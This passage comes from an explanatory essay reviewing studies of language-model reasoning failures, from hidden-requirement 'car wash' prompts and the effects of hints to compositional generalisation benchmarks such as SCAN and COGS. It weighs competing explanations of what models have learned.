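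The car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score. If the requirement determined the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model, and it stayed that high when Li and colleagues replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. They conclude that the requirement shifts the decision by a roughly constant amount but does not determine it.

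GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but mostly because it had little preference for walking, even to get coffee 10 metres away. Li and colleagues think the model makes the same kind of calculation as the others but weights the two influences differently. The falling curve alone doesn't prove this, because a person who is certain to drive 100 metres to a car wash could be even more certain to drive 10 kilometres.

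These scores also measure only the model's immediate choice, before it writes any reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, where models also gave their reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving in one of ten attempts. A hint that works on one measure may therefore fail on the other.

### From 500 prompts to 100 minimal pairs

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 everyday prompts they wrote. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement decides the answer. Sometimes an object, such as the car, has to be present. In other prompts, the obvious method can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), a precondition fails (driving on a flat tyre), or the nearby business is closed or doesn't offer the service.

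On average, the models got 84.2% of these 142 prompts right. Accuracy was only 61.5% when an object had to be present, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other kinds of requirement. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy was 84.3% when the distracting detail was weak and 70.0% when it was strong, such as a car wash right outside the front door.

Accuracy was only 73.9% on the 141 versions without the requirement. This suggests that models sometimes applied requirements that weren't there. The comparison is rough because the two versions of a scenario differed in length by about ten words on average, and the grader was another language model whose instructions described the requirement.

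Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter test from 100 minimal pairs. Each pair has two versions of a scenario separated by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better option for each version and the edit reversed their choice. Two more people checked that nothing else had changed.

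Each pair offers a demanding option, such as driving, and an easy one, such as walking. Selectivity is how much more often a model chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies than when the edit has removed it:

*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R)

*p*(A) is the proportion of demanding choices when the requirement applies, and *p*(R) is the proportion after the requirement is removed. A model that always chooses driving has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every question right in a test where driving is always correct. Li and colleagues tested ten models, seven times on each question. The table shows six of the models.

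| | Requirement applies, *p*(A) | Requirement removed, *p*(R) | Selectivity, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the rounded figures give 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which agrees with the 0.816 in the table. For the human raters, the rounded figures give 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86, but the table has 0.867 because the unrounded figures are 0.965 and 0.098.

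Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models when the requirement applied but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the demanding option whether or not the requirement applied. There was no scenario where it usually chose the easy option in both cases. All ten models wrongly chose the demanding option more often than they missed a requirement, so they all look better on the usual kind of test than on the paired test.

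The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. Selectivity also weights the two errors equally, though in practice one is often worse. For example, driving to buy a gift card only wastes a little petrol, but someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed.

Most of the missed requirements again involved objects that had to be present. GPT-5.4 chose the demanding option in only 47% of its attempts at these 16 scenarios, and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes when these requirements applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 both scored 0.96. These results are more mixed than Li and colleagues suggest when they write that leading models have not solved the car wash problem.

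### Stating the missing fact

Li and colleagues also stated the requirement in a short clause added to each question, such as one saying the couch was far too heavy to carry. Because any extra clause might change an answer, for instance by drawing attention to the couch, they wrote a second clause of similar length and structure with irrelevant content, such as one about the couch's light gray cover. The difference between the answers with each clause shows the effect of the fact itself.

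The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, changing the proportion of demanding choices by between −0.023 and +0.001, depending on the model. The relevant fact helped the models that had missed the most requirements. Compared with the irrelevant clause, it raised the proportion by 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout and by a little over 0.1 for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The other models gained at most 0.07, since they had less room to improve.

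Jo's facts about the Honda in the driveway worked less well, perhaps because they left more for the model to infer. They specified where the car was, but the model still had to connect this to the purpose of the trip. By contrast, a clause saying that a couch is too heavy to carry nearly rules out carrying it.

This was a better test than most because it showed that the content of the clause mattered. But Li and colleagues added the clauses only to questions in which the requirement applied. They didn't test whether adding the matching fact that the lamp is light enough to carry would make models choose the easy option more often. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a phrase like "too heavy" works mainly through its association with vehicles.

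### Three planned prompts and a harmful one

Next, Li and colleagues tried general instructions that don't reveal any facts. They chose three before collecting the data: think step by step, list the conditions that must be true for the goal to succeed, and break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. They tested each on four models, for 12 comparisons in total, and scored both versions of every scenario.

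Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. One of 12 comparisons could easily look successful by chance, so Li and colleagues used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. This raised the p-value for DeepSeek R1 from 0.0032 to 0.038, which is still significant. Six of the 12 estimates were negative, and the same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's estimated selectivity by 0.056.

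For GPT-5.4, the effect of listing the conditions depended on the test. On the 500 prompts, it raised the share that the model got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the minimal pairs, it raised correct choices of the demanding option by only 0.004 and incorrect choices of it by 0.049. Selectivity fell by 0.044, calculated from unrounded figures.

With the instruction, GPT-5.4 improved on the 500-prompt test both when the requirement applied (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and when it didn't (from 58.9% to 70.9%), so we can't conclude that the instruction just made the model more cautious. The two tests differ in how they pair the questions, what form the answers take and who scores them. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement between the tests to any one of these differences.

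With the same instruction, Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the 500 prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but this was misleading because the whole gain came from questions without a hidden requirement. Accuracy on the questions with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Listing conditions barely helped GPT-5.4 with questions like the car wash. Every requirement it missed on the minimal pairs involved an object that had to be present. It had missed them in the equivalent of about eight and a half of the 16 scenarios, and the gain of 0.004 amounts to less than half a scenario. Jo reported a much larger gain, from 0% to 85%, for a similar kind of instruction.

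The answer format may explain part of the difference. In Li and colleagues' test, models had to put their choice on the first line, so a model that hadn't reasoned privately beforehand would choose an option before listing any conditions. Jo blamed this order for the failures in the longer prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a reliable gain, reasons before it answers. Results on the minimal pairs may therefore understate how much these instructions could help in an ordinary conversation.

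A fourth instruction made performance much worse. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1 did about as well as before when the requirement applied, but the proportion of demanding choices when it didn't apply rose from 0.12 to 0.43, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test that included only the version of each question where the requirement applied would have shown almost no change.

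Information about the requirement can mislead a grader in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the instructions described the original requirement, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

### Selectivity can rise without better reading

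Selectivity reveals when a hint makes a model choose the unusual answer everywhere, but it doesn't prove that a successful hint made the model more sensitive to the question. Qwen3.5-27B's scores at 10 metres, +6.1 for coffee and +2.4 for the car wash, show why.

Suppose that a hint lowers every score by the same amount. If we treat walking and driving as the only options, the probability of driving at a score of *s* is 1 / (1 + e^*s*). The table applies this formula to two hypothetical hints.

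| Amount by which the hint lowers both scores | Drives to the car wash | Drives for coffee | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hint) | 8% | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 83% | 11% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 87% | 0.13 |

The gap between the two scores is always 3.7, so the model distinguishes the questions no better in the second row than in the first. Lowering both scores by the same, well-chosen amount still raises selectivity from 0.08 to 0.72, because it puts one score on each side of zero. Lowering them further puts both below zero and removes nearly all of the gain.

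Which explanation is right matters when the question changes, though a user may not care if both answers are correct. For example, Qwen3-4B would still recommend walking to the car wash after a push of 8, because its score is +12.8. A hint that widened the gap between the two scores should be more dependable than one that only shifted them. Researchers could check whether a hint widens the gap by measuring the scores at many distances with and without it.

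### Warnings that something may be wrong

A different approach is to warn the model that the request may contain a problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying sand in an open funnel or paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain about six numbers on average, such as distances, prices and times, which can lead the model to start calculating. Wu and colleagues call this attraction to prominent but irrelevant details salience bias.

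Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, rejecting the impossible part in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already fooled strong models, so these percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Models were less likely to reject requests with more numbers in them.

Wu and colleagues tried three instructions on two of the models:

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
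|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Give a one-sentence verdict on feasibility, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| The question may contain a hidden impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

These gains are large, but every request in the test was impossible, so a model that replied "this can't be done" to everything would score 100%. The third instruction even describes the kind of problem to expect. Wu and colleagues did not report how the models responded to possible requests, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, when given the same instructions. The gains therefore don't show that the models became better at distinguishing possible requests from impossible ones.

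Wu and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway. They tested four models on these cases again, this time giving only the impossible claim and asking whether it was feasible. The models rejected it at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. That seems likely, since the models had already mentioned the problem, but this check, too, included no possible claims for comparison.

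A softer hint, which asked the model to consider feasibility before answering, worked in 98.8% of these cases for GLM-5.1 but only 60.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The GLM-5.1 figure is hard to reconcile with the table. In 44.0% of all requests, the model had mentioned a problem but gone along with the request anyway. Fixing nearly all of those cases should have raised its score from about 26% to nearly 70%, unless it also began failing many requests it had previously handled correctly. None of the three instructions brought its score close to 70%.

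### An instruction to read literally

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a warning on both original and altered puzzles. They collected 158 simple text puzzles in Chinese and altered each one so that it needed a different solution. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet.

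A model might assume that the altered wording is a typo, as a sensible reader sometimes does in the noisy-channel account. Yan and colleagues therefore added a prompt in which they assured the model that the questions were correct and instructed it to follow their literal meaning strictly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with this instruction for five of the models.

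| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 → 86.2 | 29.9 → 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 → 79.0 | 26.6 → 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3 → 72.4 | 26.8 → 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 → 44.4 | 20.9 → 31.9 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1 → 86.6 | 19.4 → 17.3 |

With the hint, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro both gained about 11 points on the altered puzzles. o1 did no worse on the originals, so its average over the two kinds of puzzle rose from 58.0% to 63.6%. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average fell from 51.4% to 38.2% because it did much worse on the originals, which a test using only altered puzzles would have missed.

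Across all models, accuracy rose by about 5 points on the altered puzzles and fell by about 3 on the originals. Yan and colleagues found that the instruction often made models too strict. For example, when a puzzle asked whether a game was fair, some questioned the definition of fairness and didn't give a definite answer.

Most errors on the altered puzzles remained even when models were assured that the wording was correct. This suggests that the errors don't mainly come from models correcting a supposed typo, although a model may also ignore the assurance. In Jang and colleagues' study, a model dismissed an explicit statement about the puzzle as a typo.

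Yan and colleagues also gave models some altered puzzles with their solutions as examples, but this helped only slightly. A single example helped the largest PaLM model much more on Memo Trap. But the familiar ending is always wrong in that task, so an example may teach a model to avoid familiar endings rather than to follow the instruction. Adding questions for which the familiar ending is correct would show which of the two the model had learned.

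### Hints for reversed sentences

A hint meant to fix a reversed sentence should also be tested on the ordinary version. A useful hint must put the horse on top for "a horse riding an astronaut" and still leave the astronaut on top for "an astronaut riding a horse." We can calculate this selectivity from the share of pictures for each prompt in which the horse is the rider.

| Hint | "A horse riding an astronaut" | "An astronaut riding a horse" | Selectivity |
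|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| One that favours odd pictures | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |
| One that makes the wording count | 90% | 3% | 0.87 |

A researcher who tried only the first request would see the first two rows as successes. The test also needs passive wording. If a hint led the system to treat whatever comes first as the rider, the system would get both requests in the table right but fail on "an astronaut ridden by a horse".

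Some of the hints that work on the car wash question could do harm here. That question leaves out something the model has to add, and a model that checks whether the task is physically possible has a better chance of remembering the car. But a reversed sentence describes an unlikely event that the model has to accept, and the same check gives it a reason to reject a horse riding an astronaut, or to assume that the bartender must have blended the cocktail.

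Hints that state a missing fact are also hard to adapt to sentences like "The cocktail blended the bartender." A reader can already tell from the sentence who did the blending, so any further fact that settled the question would simply be the answer.

A reasoning format may be more promising. Before answering, a model could write down who performed the action and who underwent it, much as Jo's format made it write down the task. Amouyal and colleagues' work gives this some indirect support, because nearly all the models paraphrased sentences accurately when the grammar wasn't misleading. If a model usually gets the paraphrase right, requiring one first might help it answer consistently. But the format could also fail in the same way as Jo's task line, if the model writes down the familiar roles and so makes the error harder to correct.

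A general warning to expect strange sentences might affect a model much as a run of implausible sentences affected Bader and Meng's readers. The warning might reduce overrides in a test made up of strange sentences but cause trouble in ordinary use, where a missing word is often just a mistake.

No published study of implausible sentences seems to have tested hints while also scoring the ordinary versions. The sentences about giving would be a good place to start, because they caused so many overrides in ChatGPT. With a successful hint, a model would answer that the candle received the daughter in "the mother gave the candle the daughter", and still answer that the daughter received the candle in "the mother gave the daughter the candle".

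## What the failures show about what models have learned

If a hint did lead a model to answer that the candle received the daughter, that would show that the model can work out who received whom, but it wouldn't explain why it answered wrongly without the hint. Researchers have given four main explanations for such errors, and they imply very different things about what models have learned.

### Four accounts

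On the *no-mechanism* account, models have no way to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Marcus argued for this from Imagen's trouble with the horse and the astronaut, and he and five co-authors later made a similar case about a reasoning model in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025). They tested o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini set to high reasoning effort. They assume that anyone who has mastered a language can separate structure from content, and so can break a grammatical rule on purpose without talking nonsense and notice when a sentence has a second possible structure. The model often failed at both. They conclude that it relies on associations between words, and that more computing power alone won't readily fix this. If so, models should fail whenever those associations don't point to the correct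 answer, even when no familiar reading competes with it.

On the *strong-prior* account, models can combine the parts of a sentence, but a strong prior can outweigh the result. McCoy and colleagues' work on ciphers comes closest to this view. If the words and the prior both influence the answer, errors should tend towards the familiar reading, become more common as that reading becomes more familiar, and mostly disappear when there is no familiar reading.

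On the *graded-pattern* account, the standard that the models fail to meet may be the wrong one. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that people understand language by learning a huge network of patterns, many of which suit only certain words or contexts, rather than by applying rules that ignore which words fill them. A model that had learned language well would therefore also be sensitive to frequency, similarity and context. It should do gradually worse as sentences become less familiar, and its errors should partly resemble people's.

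Finally, on the *faulty-test* account, a wrong answer shows that the model lacks an ability only if the task was clear, the training contained enough to learn from, and the scoring was correct. If a problem with one of these caused the errors, fixing it should remove them.

| Account | Reversed sentence with a familiar rival | New combination with no familiar rival | Same task in a fairer test |
|---|---|---|---|
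| No mechanism | Fails | Fails | Still fails |
| Strong prior | Often fails | Mostly succeeds | Improves if the change weakens the prior |
| Graded patterns | Does worse the stranger the sentence | Depends on similarity to known patterns | Improves if the context is more familiar |
| Faulty test | Fails if the test is unfair | Fails if the test is unfair | Succeeds |

All four accounts allow for a model producing an astronaut on a horse when asked for a horse on an astronaut. Suppose, with invented figures, that this failure has a 95% chance under the no-mechanism account and an 80% chance under the strong-prior account. Seeing it would then favour the no-mechanism account by only about 1.2 to 1. Failure on a new combination that has no familiar rival might have a 95% chance under the first account and a 10% chance under the second, so seeing it would favour the no-mechanism account by 9.5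 to 1. Tests that use such combinations are therefore much better at separating the two accounts.

The accounts can also all be true at once. A model could understand sentences through graded patterns, have strong priors about events, and be evaluated with a badly designed test.

### Asking a model about grammar

Murphy and colleagues tested a model with 26 prompts, then ran them three more times to check that the results were stable. The model handled easy tasks, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" and working out whom a pronoun referred to. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a surreal but grammatical one. When they asked for a sentence that broke a rule, it wrote "Who did who see?", which is a normal question. It correctly rejected 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of five grammatical ones.

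Some of these results are weak evidence about whether the model differs from people. The model rejected the grammatical sentence "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", but many readers would probably reject it too, since it works only if Saul is something like a prize or a pet. The model also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", but most people at first accept the very similar sentence about people who have been to Russia. That error fits the graded-pattern account at least as well as the no-mechanism account. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

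Even a failure on an invented word may be an override by a familiar pattern. One prompt introduced "glart" as the name of an alien creature and also as a verb meaning "to please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is then grammatical, and means that glarts whom other glarts please also please glarts. The model still called the string grammatical after Murphy and colleagues added a superfluous "glarts" to the end, and again after they added three. The model may have been treating "glarts" like "buffalo" in a famous linguistics example, which repeats that word and stays grammatical at any length because, unlike "glarts" and "glart", the plural noun and the verb look the same.

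A larger problem is that most of Murphy and colleagues' prompts ask the model to judge, explain or diagram grammar. People can follow a sentence without being able to draw its syntactic tree, and perhaps models can too. The same o3-mini scored close to 100% when Emura and Sugawara asked it who did what in implausible sentences, though they had left out the hardest constructions. Murphy and colleagues' results are good evidence that o3-mini-high was unreliable at reasoning *about* grammar, but weaker evidence that it couldn't use grammar to understand a sentence.

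### SCAN and COGS

Researchers can control a model's training data by training a small model from scratch, as Lake and Baroni did with SCAN in 2018. Their networks learned to translate short instructions into sequences of actions. For example, "look opposite left twice" becomes "turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look". In one version, "jump" appears in training only on its own, alongside many instructions like "walk opposite right". The network is then tested on "jump opposite right". Anyone who knows what "jump" means and how "opposite right" works can answer "turn right, turn right, jump".

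The networks got more than 99% of new instructions right when these were drawn at random from the same collection, but about 1% of the instructions with "jump". *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) calls this a catastrophic failure on new arrangements of known parts.

COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, is closer to ordinary language. A model has to turn a sentence into a logical formula that records the roles. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is:

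\* cake(x₄) ; hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each number gives a word's position, counting from zero, and "theme" is COGS's term for the patient. In training, "hedgehog" is always a subject, but the test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. Kim and Linzen's models scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the ones that required generalisation.

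Models did much worse with new structures than with known words in new positions. In one test of structure, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The model then has to interpret such a phrase as a subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), only three of the 21 kinds of generalisation in COGS involve new structures, so later researchers built SLOG, which has 17 that do.

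The strong-prior account can explain part of these failures, at least for "hedgehog", although they seem at first to support the no-mechanism account. Nobody has a familiar story about a hedgehog that competes with the baby liking it, but the training data created a role prior by making the hedgehog a subject every time. The strong-prior account explains the failure on "jump" less well, because the network had never seen the word in a longer instruction and so had no familiar one to fall back on.

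### More kinds of phrase

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) suggests that small models fail on new structures because their training data contain too few kinds of structure. COGS has hundreds of nouns but only about three ways to build a noun phrase, which gives a model little evidence that all noun phrases can go in the same places.

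They tested this by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, but never put a phrase like "the pizza in the oven" in subject position. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on "The pizza in the oven burned" |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
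| Objects like "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Extra verb tenses made no clear difference, as Moisio and colleagues had predicted, since they don't add variety to noun phrases. More text of the original kinds didn't help either. In SCAN, the researchers added invented verbs and invented structures separately. Models went from almost complete failure to fairly high accuracy in both cases, so new structures were no harder than new words once each had similar variety.

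The last step in the table is less convincing than the others. The invented phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", put a nonsense word between two nouns. They closely resemble "the dog on a deck", and the formulas are similar too, so the figure may overstate how much the models had to generalise. The improvement was also smaller in SLOG, where average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, and accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

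Still, these results are strong evidence against the idea that a transformer can't generalise to new structures at all. They support the faulty-test account, because the original training set was too narrow to justify the conclusions people drew from it. Moisio and colleagues point out a simpler fault in two of COGS's three structural tests. The correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training, so the models have almost no chance of producing them.

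The graded-pattern account also predicts the gradual rise in accuracy. A plateau well below 100%, however varied the training became, would distinguish the two accounts, but this experiment stopped while accuracy was still rising.

Some researchers go further and call the structural tests unfair in principle. They consider a training set fair only if it shows each operation applied to every kind of phrase it will be applied to in the test. Moisio and colleagues reject this definition as too strict. People can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met before, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a model. The definition would also make it pointless to ask whether models generalise to new structures, because no model could ever count as failing.

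In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own word meanings. For each language, the network saw a few instructions with their translations and had to translate new ones. Memorising translations didn't help, because the meanings kept changing. The network and human participants each got about 80% of one set of made-up instructions right. The network also made very few errors on SCAN's "jump" test. So a standard transformer can learn to recombine words if its training rewards this, though this one still failed on COGS's new sentence structures.

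SCAN and COGS are still used. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, uses both to compare training methods. But we can't learn much from these benchmarks about the large models that people talk to. Those models were trained on many sentences with subjects like "the pizza in the oven", so the structure isn't new to them. Moisio and colleagues cite a study in which models with ordinary pretraining handled this structure without difficulty.

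### Learning to combine steps

*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) uses strings that people don't write in ordinary text. In one task, the model gets a row of short codes such as "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql". It has to start at "ab" and find the code that begins with the same two letters, which is "ab4fq". It then has to look for a code that begins with "fq", the last two letters of "ab4fq", and stop because there is none. The answer is the code to the right of each one it visited, which gives "xy wv7ql".

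The task combines moving left, finding a match and moving right. Thomm and colleagues trained a model with the LLaMA architecture on the full task and, at the same time, on simpler tasks that use these operations, such as copying a row forwards or backwards. It learned the simpler tasks perfectly, but it needed about a million examples to learn the full one, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks put together. Learning the simpler tasks didn't noticeably help. Three other tasks, including multiplying long numbers, also took more examples than their parts combined.

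A system that reused what it had learned should have needed far fewer. This is the best evidence in favour of a modest version of the no-mechanism account, in which ordinary training doesn't lead a model to reuse known steps. The strong-prior account doesn't help here, because these strings have no familiar reading. (The first task did include misleading matches between neighbouring codes, but one of the others left them out and gave a similar result.)

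However, the model did eventually learn the task, so the result concerns how efficiently it learns, not what it can represent. What the model was trained to do also mattered. When Thomm and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on the intermediate steps, it learned the task from 300,000 examples, whereas the larger model scored 0% with the same number.

GPT-4 and Gemini were also unreliable when given the tasks with instructions and a few examples. But they sometimes failed at the simpler tasks too, and a model that can't do the parts will fail at the whole for that reason alone, so these results are poor evidence about composition. Both models are also several generations old.

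### Four words in an unusual order

Researchers usually can't control how large models are trained, so they test how the models follow instructions. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) took 192 sets of four words and built a test called Ordered CommonGen, which they gave to 36 models. For each set, a model had to write sentences that used the words in each of the 24 possible orders. The order "dog, catch, frisbee, throw" is easy to follow, as in "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it." For "throw, dog, frisbee, catch", one solution is "She would throw her dog a frisbee so he could catch it."

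| Model | All four words, any order | Specified order, without asking for it | Specified order, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99% | 19% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 19% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 26% | 34% |

The largest Llama model, the best of the 36, nearly always used all the words, and the instruction raised its score by 55 points, so it had clearly processed the instruction. When models failed, they often used a natural order instead, and some wrote the same sentence for different specified orders. This favours the strong-prior account, because a model that could not combine the words would not have improved so much, and one that followed only the words would have made fewer mistakes.

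A planning problem could produce some of the same errors. A model writes from left to right, so if it begins "She would throw", it needs to have planned a suitable ending. None of the 36 models was a reasoning model, and one that can draft several sentences before answering may do much better. The 74% therefore describes an earlier generation of models and is weak evidence about the leading ones of 2026. Sakai and colleagues also base their claim that people can write a sentence for any order on linguistic theory, though four words in an awkward order would slow most people down.

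### Adjectives that change the conclusion

A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. A reader has to work out what each adjective does to the noun to tell these cases apart. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on inferences like these. They also tested whether the models could tell when a sentence still follows without its adjective. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but if the police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief. A third test used words like "trenchcoat", which is a kind of coat, and "turncoat", which isn't.

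The models' answers varied widely and didn't reliably improve with size or with training to follow instructions. On the test with records and thieves, for example, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 before that training and 18 after. The models' internal states were much more consistent. Probes recovered information about the right answers better than chance in every model, usually best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional knowledge but use it unevenly.

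Their conclusion would fit the strong-prior account, in which a preference outweighs what the model has worked out. But the scores suggest that the preference may have nothing to do with adjectives. On the test about elephants and cars, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, probably because each gave the same answer to every question. The score is the average of the F1 scores for "follows" and "doesn't follow". If both answers are equally common and a model always says "follows", half its answers are right and it finds every case that does follow, so its F1 for "follows" is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. Its F1 for "doesn't follow" is 0, so the average is 0.333, or 33.33 out of 100.

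A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to combine adjectives with nouns. It may have misinterpreted the question or the answer format, which would be a fault in the test. The comparison also favoured the probes, because researchers train a probe on labelled examples of the task it then performs. Dhar and colleagues are careful not to claim that the models use the information the probes found. So the study shows that wrong answers are a poor guide to what a model encodes, but it can't establish whether a strong prior or a faulty test caused them.

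### Do people follow rules?

All these tests assume that the parts determine a correct result. Weissweiler and colleagues think researchers have relied on this assumption too much. Green tea, for example, is more yellow than green, and a green card gives someone a path to citizenship. In SCAN, anyone who learns the verb "dax" should know what "dax twice" means, but "think twice" means to hesitate. People also stretch patterns to fit new words. They understand "three rest stops" in "three rest stops ago" as a length of time, because "ago" normally follows a length of time.

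This view is, or was until recently, a minority one among researchers in the field. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 79 researchers in which 87% thought language models weren't compositional enough, but only 39% thought a model needs explicit symbolic rules.

Their examples are good evidence that word meanings depend on context, but they are much less relevant to who did what to whom. Weissweiler and colleagues point out that "love" means something different in "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes". In either sense, though, the mosquitoes do the loving in the first sentence and the girl does in the second. People come close to following a general rule when they assign these roles, and Bader and Meng's readers rarely reversed them in simple sentences that put the subject first. Weissweiler and colleagues allow for patterns that work like rules as a limiting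 case. A model that gets these sentences wrong is therefore not making a human kind of error.

The account does better with sentences like "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which people and ChatGPT both often misread. It also explains why the frequency of words and scenes affects so many results. But the strong-prior account predicts both findings too. The two accounts differ over whether a model has some general way of assigning roles underneath its preferences, or only many patterns of different sizes. McCoy and colleagues' formula for a model's internal states still worked for a word in a position they hadn't fitted it to, which suggests a fairly general way of assigning roles, at least in the models they studied.

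The graded-pattern account is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any result. If a model handles a new sentence correctly, a proponent can say the sentence was similar enough to familiar ones, and if the model fails, that the sentence was too different. To test the account, researchers would need to measure similarity in advance and then predict which sentences the model would get wrong.

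### Competence and performance

Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky distinguish *competence*, what someone knows about their language, from *performance*, how they use it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" still knows how English verbs agree with their subjects. The same distinction could apply to a model that has an ability but doesn't always use it.

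In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) revisited a comparison between people and models. The task was to choose the next verb in sentences like "The actors that the boy behind the daughters…". The verb must agree with "boy", so the right choice is "interrupts" and not "interrupt", even though the nouns on either side of "boy" are plural. Earlier researchers had found that people did better than models, which scored below chance on the hardest sentences.

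But the people had completed 40 practice trials before the experiment, with feedback after each answer, while the models got only the start of the sentence. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, a few correct sentences to read first, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." These sentences shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentences, and all were easier than the hardest test sentences.

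| Sentences before the test item | Errors on the hardest kind of item |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Two | 19.2% |
| Eight | 15.8% |

With this help, the model did better than people on the hardest items. (According to one caption in the paper, error rates with eight sentences were below 10% for every kind of item, but this doesn't match the detailed figures.) Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that, even after training, people weren't clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest kinds of sentence. Only 55 people took part, and each saw the hardest kind five times, so how much they improved with practice is uncertain.

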